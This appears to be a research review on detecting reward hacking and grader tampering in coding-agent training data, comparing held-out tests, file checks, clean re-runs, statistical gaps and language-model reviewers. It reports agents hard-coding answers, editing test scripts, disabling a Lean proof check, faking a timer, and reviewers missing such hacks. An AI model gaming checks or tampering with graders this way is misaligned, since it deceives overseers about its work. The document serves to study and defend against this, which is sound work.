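Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, tried held-out tests and file checks on the same submissions. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, they held out a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. Each agent then had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, the remaining tests and the script that ran them, all of which it could edit. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

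A person reviewed a submission if it passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, if the agent had changed or deleted a test file, or if any of several language-model judges flagged it. These criteria selected 27 cases. Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. The counts below cover the other 145 problems and are calculated from the published percentages.

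| Agent | Kind of submission | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests only | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Legitimate | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Claude Code | Reward hack | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Code | Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Codex | Legitimate | 112 | 1 | 30 |
| Codex | Reward hack | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex | Heuristic | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Legitimate | 85 | 1 | 53 |
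| Gemini CLI | Reward hack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Deleted the test file | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A heuristic solution works for some inputs without solving the problem in general. One of Claude Code's solutions, for example, used brute force on small inputs and returned 0 for every large one. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but don't count it as reward hacking. A developer who wants demonstrations of real solutions would probably want to remove heuristic solutions too.

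The visible tests accepted 276 of these submissions, and the held-out tests flagged nine: two hacks, three heuristics and four legitimate solutions. Three more heuristics passed every held-out test. Gabor and colleagues blame a poor spread of test cases in the original problem set. Holding out a random share of those cases can't fix this, because the held-out tests have the same gaps as the visible ones.

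The held-out tests flagged four of the 262 legitimate solutions that passed the visible tests, or about 1.5%. Three used an algorithm that was too slow and one missed an edge case, and each failed only one held-out test. An auditor could avoid flagging them by requiring two failed tests, but the paper doesn't report how many hacks this rule would miss.

Hacking was much more common on the nine ambiguous problems, where hard-coding is sometimes nearly the only way to pass. Eight hacks there passed the visible tests, and the held-out tests caught five of them. Across all 154 problems, the held-out tests caught seven of the ten hard-coded solutions that had passed the visible tests. Agents often combined hard-coded answers with a general algorithm, which let them pass many of the held-out tests.

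Hard-coding is gaming rather than tampering, though. Only Gemini edited a test file, and it did so once. It changed the test script in response to an apparent input/output problem and also removed the time limit. The file check caught the edit, but held-out tests could not have, because the final code was correct even under the original script. One case is far too few to estimate how much tampering either check catches.

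The file check also flagged harmless deletions. Gemini deleted the test script five times according to the paper's tables, or six according to its main text, each time after solving the problem correctly. Gabor and colleagues suspect it learned in training to clean up its own temporary files. Only one of the six or seven flagged submissions involved an edit to the tests.

### The comparison with model judges

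Gabor and colleagues also had seven language models judge all 308 Codex and Claude Code submissions for reward hacking, using the problem statement and final code. The paper counts 12 submissions as reward hacking, although the hacks in its tables add up to 11. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 and wrongly flagged three other submissions, for a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of about 1%. Both misses and two of the false alarms came from ambiguous problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest judge, missed six of the 12.

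They conclude that the judges were highly effective and that held-out tests added little. When they later tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they dropped the held-out tests and kept a single judge.

The comparison makes the judges look more effective than they would be on stored data. Of the four hacks by Codex and Claude Code on unambiguous problems, two failed the visible tests and so would not have entered a dataset of accepted solutions. The judges also saw only the final code, so they would have had no evidence of tampering if an agent had edited the test script and submitted ordinary-looking code.

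The 83% also depends on the assumption that unflagged submissions were clean, which Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked. Any hack that every check missed therefore counts as honest. If there were three such hacks among the 308 submissions, GPT-5's recall would fall from 10 out of 12 to 10 out of 15, or 67%.

### Held-out tests on larger programs

Holding out more of the same tests is a weak check when the visible tests cover each feature separately. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, wrote held-out tests that combine features instead. In their database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. They measure the gap

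Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the code passes and s_test the share of held-out tests. The held-out tests add no requirements beyond the written specification, so Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking.

Coding agents attempted 30 tasks, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. They passed nearly all the visible tests throughout, but the largest gap between visible and held-out test scores was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs.

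That compiler is plainly a cheat, but many of the other gaps could be honest failures. An agent that isn't good enough at large programs may build features that work separately but break when combined, and the weaker models did have larger gaps. A large gap is still a good reason not to use the code as a demonstration, but it isn't evidence that the agent interfered with the grader.

Honest runs usually score somewhat worse on held-out data too. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, most runs showed at least a slight drop, and the median drop was much larger for hacked runs. However, the judge that labelled runs as hacked had seen the held-out scores, so the paper treats the agreement between the labels and the score drops as a consistency check, not independent confirmation.

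### A matched comparison and a scorer that failed

To tell whether a gap is suspicious, an auditor needs to know what similar honest work looks like. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison for contamination, a related problem in which a model has already seen a benchmark's answers. The study didn't cover tampering or re-run any stored trajectories, but an auditor could borrow its design.

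They first reviewed nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. For each one, they asked whether answers could have leaked through training data, searches during the test, or the testing software. They couldn't rule out any of the 27 possible leaks, but they confirmed incidents in only four configurations, all involving the testing software.

For the matched comparison, the researchers paired 199 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with bug fixes from the same repositories that were not in the benchmark. The two items in each pair were similar in date, description length and size of change. The researchers chose the pairs before looking at any model's answers. They then asked two models to name the files that needed changing, with up to three guesses.

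In about 30% of both groups, the bug description already named a file that needed changing. Removing every pair with such a description, and one pair where both bugs were the same, left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 was right on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones. The 95% confidence interval for that 10-point difference runs from −3 to +23 points, so Yang and colleagues call the result inconclusive. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a 7-point difference, with an interval from −7 to +21.

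Their second test asked the models to reproduce the actual fix. An automatic scorer checked each response for at least one distinctive line that matched the accepted change exactly, ignoring spacing. Before relying on the scorer, they compared its results with human labels on a sample of responses. Human labelers found two reproductions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both of which the scorer missed, and three by GPT-4.1, of which it caught one. The scorer also wrongly flagged two other DeepSeek responses.

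Yang and colleagues had also run the scorer against fixes for unrelated bugs, where it produced no false matches. That test alone would have made the scorer look very precise, but two of the three responses it flagged in the real data were false alarms. They declined to draw conclusions from the scorer. An auditor who tests a tampering detector only on made-up negatives could be misled in the same way.

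Matching would help with held-out tests too. If trajectories with suspicious file edits fail held-out tests twice as often as the rest, the edits may be tampering, or the agents may have made them mostly in difficult repositories, where honest code also fails more often. Comparing each suspicious trajectory with an unsuspicious one that made a change of similar size in the same repository would help separate the two explanations.

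### When the new tests are wrong

A fresh check can also fail because its tests are bad. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the 138.

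In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details, so they rejected many working solutions. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python type hints, but the tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the problem. Any solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. Overall, 59.4% of the audited problems were flawed. The sample consisted of hard problems, so this figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, but the flawed problems in the sample alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

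OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

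Other faults in SWE-bench Pro let bad code pass. The engineers chose low test coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents did so for 4.1%. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor who checked 100 random problems with help from Claude also found many tests too lenient. One task required letting users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. Another task's tests expected the wrong answer, so a correct solution would fail.

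Held-out tests that are too strict can flag more honest solutions than hacks. Suppose 1,000 accepted trajectories include 20 hard-coded solutions, and new held-out tests catch 14 of them, the same share as in EvilGenie. If the new tests are too strict on a tenth of the tasks and reject half of the honest solutions there, they also flag 49 honest trajectories. Only 14 of the 63 flagged trajectories, or 22%, are hacks.

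Those false alarms can also bias the remaining data. OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests. In one case, the tests required a specific parameter that the problem didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. An agent that copies the original fix would have the same advantage over one that solves the problem honestly. Discarding solutions that fail such tests could therefore increase the share of copied answers in the data.

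Researchers can improve the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generates tests for the parts of the program that a fix affects, then writes plausible but incorrect fixes that pass the existing tests and adds new tests to reject them. An easier step is to run all of a project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that running only the test files changed along with the original fix noticeably inflated the models' scores.

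### What survives a clean re-run

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) combined file hashes with re-scoring on three machine-learning tasks in which the agent could edit both the training script and the scoring script. In 240 control episodes with the scoring script unprotected, the agent edited no files, yet the reported and recomputed scores disagreed in 11 episodes (3–6%, depending on the language model). Atinafu and Cohen treat a mismatch as inconclusive unless a changed hash or a forbidden file access supports it, so they recorded no false positives. But because the control agent never edited a file, the experiment couldn't measure how often the hash check would flag legitimate edits.

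They also ran scripted attacks that both altered the scoring script and trained on the test data. Scoring with a clean copy of the script defeated the alteration every time, but training on the test data succeeded in every episode, because an unaltered script also gives a high score to a model that has already seen the answers.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (*BenchShield*, 2026) provide the broadest evidence on this kind of separation. They studied 456 trajectories from public benchmark runs, 314 of which contained reward hacking, and worked out which exploits each of six protections would have prevented. Running the grader in a separate environment, the protection closest to a clean re-run, did best. It would have closed the routes agents used in 82–95% of the affected tasks for four kinds of exploit: reading hidden material, controlling the grader's files, slipping undeclared files into scoring,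 and writing to the place the reward came from. It would not have helped with graders that treat a crash as a pass or accept inadequate work.

These figures measure prevention. A separate grader can keep hidden answers away from the agent during the episode. A later re-run would do worse against this kind of tampering because it can't undo the copying.

One agent got full marks from a separate grader for an invalid proof, using only the file it was supposed to submit. The task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose core program, the kernel, checks that proofs are valid. The agent's submission switched off the kernel check, so the proof passed even though the grader rebuilt the project from scratch. A clean re-run would also pass it, and a file check would find the grader's files unchanged. Zheng and colleagues also found graders that loaded submissions in a format that can execute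 code, which let the agent's code run during grading.

They also estimated that making the task files read-only would have prevented only about a third of the cases where agents gained control of something the grader relied on. In the others, agents changed installed packages, wrote through a running service, or put the exploit in the submission itself. A file check that covers only the task's own files would probably miss most of those too.

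### What each check catches

The table applies when the held-out tests run in a clean environment and the file check compares only the grader's files before and after the episode.

| What happened | Held-out tests | Clean re-run | File check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edited the tests, and its code is wrong | Usually catch | Catches | Catches |
| Agent edited the tests, and its code is correct | Miss | Misses | Catches |
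| Agent edited the tests and later restored them, and its code is wrong | Usually catch | Catches | Misses |
| Agent altered installed packages so that wrong code passed | Usually catch | Catches | Misses |
| Submission switches off part of the grading | Often miss | Misses | Misses |
| Agent hard-coded the visible answers | Usually catch | Misses | Misses |
| Agent copied a correct answer | Miss | Misses | Misses |
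| Honest code is slow or misses an edge case | Falsely report | Passes it | Passes it |
| Honest code conflicts with an overly strict new test | Falsely report | Passes it | Passes it |
| Honest code gives varying results between runs | May falsely report | May falsely report | Passes it |
| Agent deleted or updated tests harmlessly | Pass it | Passes it | Falsely reports |

Copied answers are a problem for all three checks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from projects' commit histories. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which one agent matched customer records by analysing the data and another downloaded the hidden labels from a public repository. Both received the same reward, and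 the difference was visible only in the steps they took, not in the files they submitted.

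## Can a mismatch between reward and outcome reveal tampering?

A mismatch between reward and outcome can reveal tampering, but mostly where tampering is rare and the auditor has a second signal of success that the agent did not influence. That signal might be a stricter judge's score, a customer's later complaint, or the held-out tests described above. It is usually rougher than a trusted function and often differs from the recorded reward even on honest work, so the auditor looks for differences that are unusually large for the task.

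### A standardised gap

Suppose the recorded reward r and the second signal s both run from 0 to 1. The gap for a trajectory is g = r − s, and its standardised gap is

z = (g − m) / σ

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap on honest trajectories for the same task. Say a trajectory has a recorded reward of 1, and an independent judge gives the work 0.55. The gap is 0.45. If honest trajectories on that task have an average gap of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08, then z = (0.45 − 0.10)/0.08, or about 4.4, and the trajectory deserves a closer look. On another task the judge may be much harsher, so that honest gaps average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The same gap of 0.45 then gives a z of only 0.3.

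*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines a similar gap for a whole policy and warns that it changes with the units and offset of the score. The paper suggests also reporting the gap after subtracting the starting policy's gap, which separates hacking learned in training from a score that was badly calibrated from the start. But the subtraction hides any exploit the starting policy already used.

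Flagging a single trajectory is difficult because the second signal's noise on one attempt can be as large as the effect of tampering. Flagging a whole task, or one version of an environment, is easier because the noise averages out over many attempts. If 5% of accepted honest trajectories normally fail the second check, an auditor expects five failures in 100, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Twenty failures in 100 on one task would be almost seven standard deviations above that. The auditor would know that something was wrong with the task, but not which, if any, of the 20 trajectories involved tampering. A faulty update to the environment could cause the same jump, so it helps to compare the failure rate before and after each release.

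The auditor can also use the average gap to tell when tampering began in a training run. The auditor plots the gap at each training step, finds where it begins to rise, and treats everything the model generated after that point as suspect.

### Six detectors on simulated agents

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested six detectors on 15,247 episodes in which simulated agents played Atari games, controlled robot bodies and navigated grids. They reported the results in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, which they later retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

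Only two of the detectors compare the reward with the true objective. One flags an episode when the ratio between reward and objective departs from its usual value, and the other when their correlation drops by more than 0.5 within a 50-step window. Two more check for unusual action sequences and for scores far outside the normal range.

The remaining two detectors target tampering, and neither looks for a gap between reward and outcome. The "reward tampering" detector summarises an episode's rewards with ten statistics, such as their variance, trend and number of sudden jumps, and flags unusual combinations. It would be of little use on most coding data, where an honest pass and a tampered pass both have a single reward of 1. The "wireheading" detector uses checksums and traces of system calls to find unauthorised changes to the reward signal.

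Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found hacking in about 459 (21.3%). Together, the detectors caught 81.7% of the episodes with hacking (recall), and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged contained hacking (precision). Reward tampering had the worst results of the six categories, with 74.8% recall and 72.1% precision.

The tampering figures are also based on few cases. Three other categories account for 89.7% of the hacking episodes, which leaves about 47 for tampering, wireheading and exploiting software bugs combined. Even if all 47 were tampering, the 95% margin of error on a recall of 75% would be about ±12 percentage points.

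Precision would be much lower on a dataset with fewer hacks. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 6%. If only 1% of episodes contained hacking and the detectors performed equally well, about 12% of the flagged episodes would be real hacks.

Nobody labelled the other 13,091 episodes, so those episodes can't establish the detectors' recall. Shihab and colleagues counted one of them as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. A hacking episode that all six missed therefore counts as honest, and the detectors are scored as correct for not flagging it. One or two detectors flagged another 18.3% (about 2,400 episodes), which also don't count as hacking. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this method is circular and use the 13,091 episodes only to explore trends. Overlap between detectors can help estimate how many cases they all missed, but only under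 further assumptions.

They also say their framework needs a well-defined true objective. In the simulations, a panel of five experts agreed on one for each environment, but an auditor with an old log has to find a substitute.

### A secure and an insecure verifier

Coding environments can be built to provide the second signal. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed called djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind of exploit can fool its own insecure verifier, and the testbed also includes a secure verifier. The gap is the insecure verifier's reward minus the secure verifier's.

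Some of the exploits are gaming, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. Another is input tampering, which works because the insecure verifier calculates the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code. The code can therefore replace them with inputs whose answers are already known.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained Qwen 3 models on these problems and tracked the average gap, which rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were false alarms. When an insecure verifier had too few tests, it passed honest code with bugs. The secure verifier rejected that code, which produced the same gap as a successful exploit. The researchers say later versions of the dataset have fewer of these cases.

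With old data, the original grader serves as the insecure verifier, and the auditor has to supply the secure one. As with any recomputed reward, a gap between their rewards is a reason to relabel or drop the trajectory, but it doesn't prove tampering.

### How early the reasoning earns the reward

If an agent copied a correct answer, a second check of the outcome won't reveal a mismatch with the reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the reward with the amount of reasoning the model needed to earn it. The paper's method, TRACE, assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the task.

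TRACE cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately each time. The original grader scores these early answers. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward plotted against the percentage of reasoning kept.

Suppose the cuts keep 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. An honest solution might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, for an area of 0.25. A model that had found a leaked answer might earn 0.2, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.88. The auditor flags any area above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning, assuming that model was not yet hacking.

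To use TRACE, an auditor has to keep the flawed grader that recomputation would replace, because a corrected grader might no longer reward the shortcut. The auditor also needs the stored reasoning and the model that wrote it, and many old logs will lack one or the other.

The researchers planted loopholes and trained small Qwen2.5 models to exploit them. In one maths setting, the prompt contained the answer, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, near 1.0 in maths and about 0.6 in coding. A larger language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7 in maths and less than 0.1 in coding.

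None of the loopholes in the TRACE experiments let the model alter the grader, so the experiments covered leaks and gaming but did not measure how much tampering TRACE would catch. Agents usually tamper through tool calls, and applying TRACE to those would require restoring the agent's files at each truncation point.

TRACE can also fail on the hacks it was designed for. After a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned that the grader rewarded any code containing "else", it stopped writing reasoning, so TRACE had nothing to cut. If a model was already hacking before training, the threshold is higher and later hacks are harder to spot. Honest answers also score higher if the model habitually keeps reasoning after it has found the answer. The follow-up *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) measures early commitment without a grader and treats it as grounds for suspicion, not proof.

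TRACE scores can also help locate a faulty part of a dataset. In one experiment, about a quarter of the training problems contained leaked answers. Wang, Joshi and colleagues split the responses into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them. The model correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole. When they clustered the responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead, the comparison did not reveal the loophole.

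### Dating the start of hacking

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built training runs in which they could calculate when hacking began. In rubric-based training, a language model judges each response against written criteria. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. The average gap at training step t is

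G(t) = average of (score with the bonus − score without it)

A gap of 0.10 therefore means that 20% of the responses received the bonus.

They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, each with one type of bonus, and six runs produced hacking. They dated its onset to the first step at which the gap and the share of top-scoring responses with the rewarded feature both passed their thresholds. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common onset step as the reference.

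They then tested whether a detector could find these dates without seeing the gap. Their detection agent, a language model with data-analysis tools, had access to the prompts, responses, criteria and combined scores. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed what had changed, measured how common the change was at intermediate steps, and narrowed down the date. For comparison, a fixed monitor used the same language model to read three responses, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

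| Run | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instruction following, favoured words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instruction following, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, favoured words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No alert |
| Health, friendly tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No alert |
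| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No alert |

The agent's date for the hacking was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the fixed-format run, where the hacking emerged gradually and the agent's date still fell within the reference range. The fixed monitor raised no alert on three of the six runs, and a second version that was also given the scores missed the same three. In one of those runs, the model had learned to end its responses with phrases such as "feel free to ask". These phrases look harmless in any single response and become suspicious only when they are rare early in training and persistent later.

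A detector can recognise hacking and still be badly wrong about when it began. In a development run, an agent using a different model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631 instead of step 116. An auditor who relied on that estimate would keep more than 500 steps of contaminated data.

Even the reference date is too late a cutoff for cleaning data. The lowest gap threshold was 0.08, which the run reaches only when about 16% of responses earn the bonus. Deleting everything from the reference date onward would leave the earlier hacks in the dataset, so a cautious auditor would choose a much earlier cutoff. The auditor also can't use the date from a similar run, because *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs on coding problems, found that the onset depended on the training recipe and chance as well as on the model's initial tendency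 to hack.

In the six runs, one small model exploited a judge it couldn't alter. Rare tampering would be harder to date. In the o4-mini data described earlier, about 1.2% of accepted attempts were false passes. That rate would produce an average gap of only 0.012, far below any threshold Wang, Hao and colleagues used.

### When tampering looks normal

Standardising the gap requires knowing what honest gaps look like. If the auditor calculates m and σ from the log under audit, any tampering raises both. Suppose honest gaps average 0.10 and tampered ones 0.80, each with a standard deviation of 0.08. With 1% tampering, a typical tampered trajectory is 6.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 10% it is 2.8 above, and with 30% only 1.5. If the gaps within each group are roughly normally distributed, a cutoff of 3 catches nearly all of the tampering at the 1% rate, about 29% of it at the 10%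 rate and none at the 30% rate.

The median and a similarly robust measure of spread help as long as most trajectories are honest. On the hardest tasks, though, tampered trajectories can outnumber honest ones among those the grader accepted, which makes the honest ones look unusual.

Flagging a fixed share of the data has the same weakness. Shihab and colleagues' tampering detector uses a cutoff at the 90th percentile of its anomaly scores. An auditor who set that cutoff on the log itself would flag 10% of the episodes, however many were tampered. If a third of all episodes were tampered, recall could not exceed 30%. Comparing trajectories in groups doesn't avoid the problem. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that the ratio of honest to hacked trajectories in a group significantly affected how well language models detected the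 hacks.

The gap is also zero when both signals are wrong by the same amount, which can happen when both graders read a file the agent falsified.

### Limits on any method

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines how well any method can learn from a fixed dataset after an adversary has changed a fraction ε of its records. It covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features.

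They proved that, in the worst case, the learned policy's expected total reward must fall short of the best policy's by an amount of order d × ε times the episode length. This holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and collecting more data with the same share of corruption doesn't remove the gap.

The proof is easiest to follow when d is the number of state-action pairs. At least one pair must account for no more than 1/d of the data, and the adversary can make all its changes there. With 100 pairs and 0.1% of the records corrupted, up to 10% of that pair's records can be false, enough to raise its average reward by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose another pair's reward lies halfway between the first pair's true and inflated averages. The data look the same whether the first pair is really better or only appears better because of tampering, so whichever pair the learner chooses,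 it loses 0.05 per step in one of the two cases. Once ε reaches 1/d, here 1%, the adversary can replace every record of the rare pair.

An agent that tampers for reward isn't trying to ruin a dataset, so the worst case may be too pessimistic. But tampering tends to cluster on hard tasks, where there are few honest successes to outweigh it.

The second result applies when the data lacks full coverage, meaning it has too little evidence about some actions. Zhang and colleagues proved that no method can then adapt to an unknown ε. If a method always finds the best policy on clean data, corruption can make it choose a much worse one.

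For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 records of two actions, each with a reward of 0 or 1. Action A appears 500 times with an average reward of 0.7, and action B appears 9,500 times with an average of 0.5. The records may be accurate, in which case A is better. Or an adversary may have changed 200 of A's rewards from 0 to 1, in which case A's true average is 0.3 and B is better. The dataset is the same in both cases. A method that learns correctly from clean data has to choose A, so it loses an average reward of 0.2 per decision if the data is corrupt.

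A learner that could still act would try A more often, and an auditor can similarly run new attempts under a secure grader. An upper limit on ε also helps, because it lets the learner discount the apparent value of actions with little data. The remaining error in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm grows with √ε. With full coverage, their method doesn't require ε as an input. They leave open whether the factor d is also unavoidable in imitation learning, so the theorem doesn't establish how much damage a small share of tampering can do in a demonstration dataset.

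## How well do language-model reviewers find tampering that the grader passed?

A language model can read everything an agent did in an episode, including steps that held-out tests and clean re-runs don't check. On runs that people had labelled, the best reviewer caught 87% of reward hacking while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs. Reviewers did much worse on a benchmark of hacks written to be subtle. None of the studies below reports recall for tampering alone among episodes the grader accepted, so their figures are only a rough guide to what a reviewer would catch in a filtered dataset.

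### How a reviewer works

An auditor gives the reviewer the task description and the stored trajectory, including the agent's tool calls and their output, its file changes, and its written reasoning if it was logged. The auditor can also include the recorded reward, which shows whether the attempt passed. The judges that Gabor and colleagues tested were given only the problem and the final code.

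The prompt then asks whether the agent interfered with the grading or earned its reward without doing the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asks for a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. It splits each transcript into chunks and includes the transcript's first five messages in every chunk, so the reviewer always sees the task.

Splitting a transcript into chunks can hide evidence. If the agent edits a file in one chunk and the grader reads it in another, the reviewer never sees both steps together. Splitting can also produce more false alarms on long transcripts. If each chunk of an honest transcript has a 1% chance of a high score, and the auditor flags any transcript with at least one high-scoring chunk, the auditor will flag about 10% of honest ten-chunk transcripts.

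An auditor could reasonably keep transcripts that score below 3, drop those above 8, and send the rest to a person. But METR found that its reviewers rarely used the middle of the scale, so the person would see few transcripts and nobody would check the reviewer's confident mistakes. The auditor should therefore also have someone read a sample of the transcripts with very low and very high scores.

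### METR's labelled transcripts

To measure how well its reviewers worked, METR needed transcripts with known answers. In October 2025 it released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts in which agents built on 21 models attempted 403 software and research tasks.

To find reward hacking, the researchers searched existing runs for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "patch", and used a language model to help classify transcripts. People then reviewed every candidate and confirmed 103 runs in which a model had hacked without being instructed to. They also confirmed that 1,014 other runs were benign. Another 8,229 runs are only presumed benign, and METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. That would be about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of confirmed hacks, although some could contain unwanted behaviour other than reward hacking. The researchers tested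 the language-model reviewers only on runs that people had checked.

The best reviewer, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, and it equals the probability that the reviewer gives a randomly chosen hacking run a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect ones 1.0.

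AUROC covers every cutoff, including ones that flag half of the honest data, so a high score doesn't guarantee good results at a cutoff an auditor could use. METR therefore also measured recall at a false positive rate of 5%, roughly the rate its staff could handle during an evaluation. It reports recall of 80–90% for its best reviewers, and 87% for reward hacking specifically.

If 100 of 10,000 accepted trajectories were tampered with, a reviewer with the same error rates would flag 87 of them, along with 495 honest ones. Only 15% of the flagged trajectories would be tampered, so dropping them all would remove more than five honest trajectories for every tampered one. Having a person read all 582 would avoid that loss but take far more time. Either way, the 13 tampered trajectories that the reviewer missed would stay in the dataset.

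Recall on a real dataset could be lower than 87%. The test labels cover both failed and successful attempts at hacking, while a filtered dataset contains only the hacks that fooled the grader. The search for examples also favoured hacks that produced strange scores or suspicious words. Hacks without those signs may be missing from the test and are probably harder for a reviewer to catch. Even without these biases, a recall measured on 103 cases has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

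The test also covers rule violations other than tampering. In one labelled run, the task prohibited training a model on handwritten answers, but the agent wrote some and trained on them. This did not change how the grader works.

Reviewers missed some obvious tampering. In one run, an agent told to speed up a program replaced Python's clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the change as shrinking the time seen by the scorer. OpenAI's o4-mini still gave the run a score of 0, with an explanation that praised the agent's legitimate optimisations and denied that the agent had altered any timers. METR thinks better prompts would help, since it used the same prompt for every reviewer and did not refine it.

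Removing the agent's reasoning made little difference to how well reviewers detected reward hacking. METR suggests that this is because a hack has to appear in the agent's actions or code. The comparison is weak because few of the hacking runs had visible reasoning, but it gives some hope that reviewers can find hacks in old logs that contain only actions.

### Judging trajectories alone and in groups

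Language-model reviewers did much worse in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, published in January 2026. Its benchmark contains 517 coding conversations, 268 of which include at least one of 54 kinds of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the hacks subtle and let them emerge gradually. Three software engineers reviewed the conversations and accepted about 81%.

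The researchers gave six language models one, five or ten trajectories at a time. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it judged trajectories alone and 63% when it compared them in groups. The paper defines detection rate as a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for identifying hacks and for identifying honest trajectories, although it sometimes describes the rate as the share of hacks found.

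A model's macro F1 can be much higher than its recall, the share of hacks it catches, and that difference matters to an auditor. On the benchmark's full set of trajectories, a model that never flagged honest work could reach a macro F1 of 45% by catching only one hack in eight, and 63% by catching about 35% of them. A coin toss would catch half of the hacks, flag half of the honest work, and score about 50%. These equivalents are rough because the experiments varied the mix of hacked and honest trajectories.

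Claude Opus 4.5 was extremely cautious when it judged trajectories alone, never flagging an honest one but missing most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it saw ten at a time. Other trajectories give a reviewer examples of normal work, which may make a shortcut easier to notice. But the published prompt contains instructions to compare multiple trajectories and find outliers. If the researchers used the same prompt for single trajectories, it may have lowered those scores.

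Groups helped more when most of their members were honest, which may not be the case on the hardest tasks.

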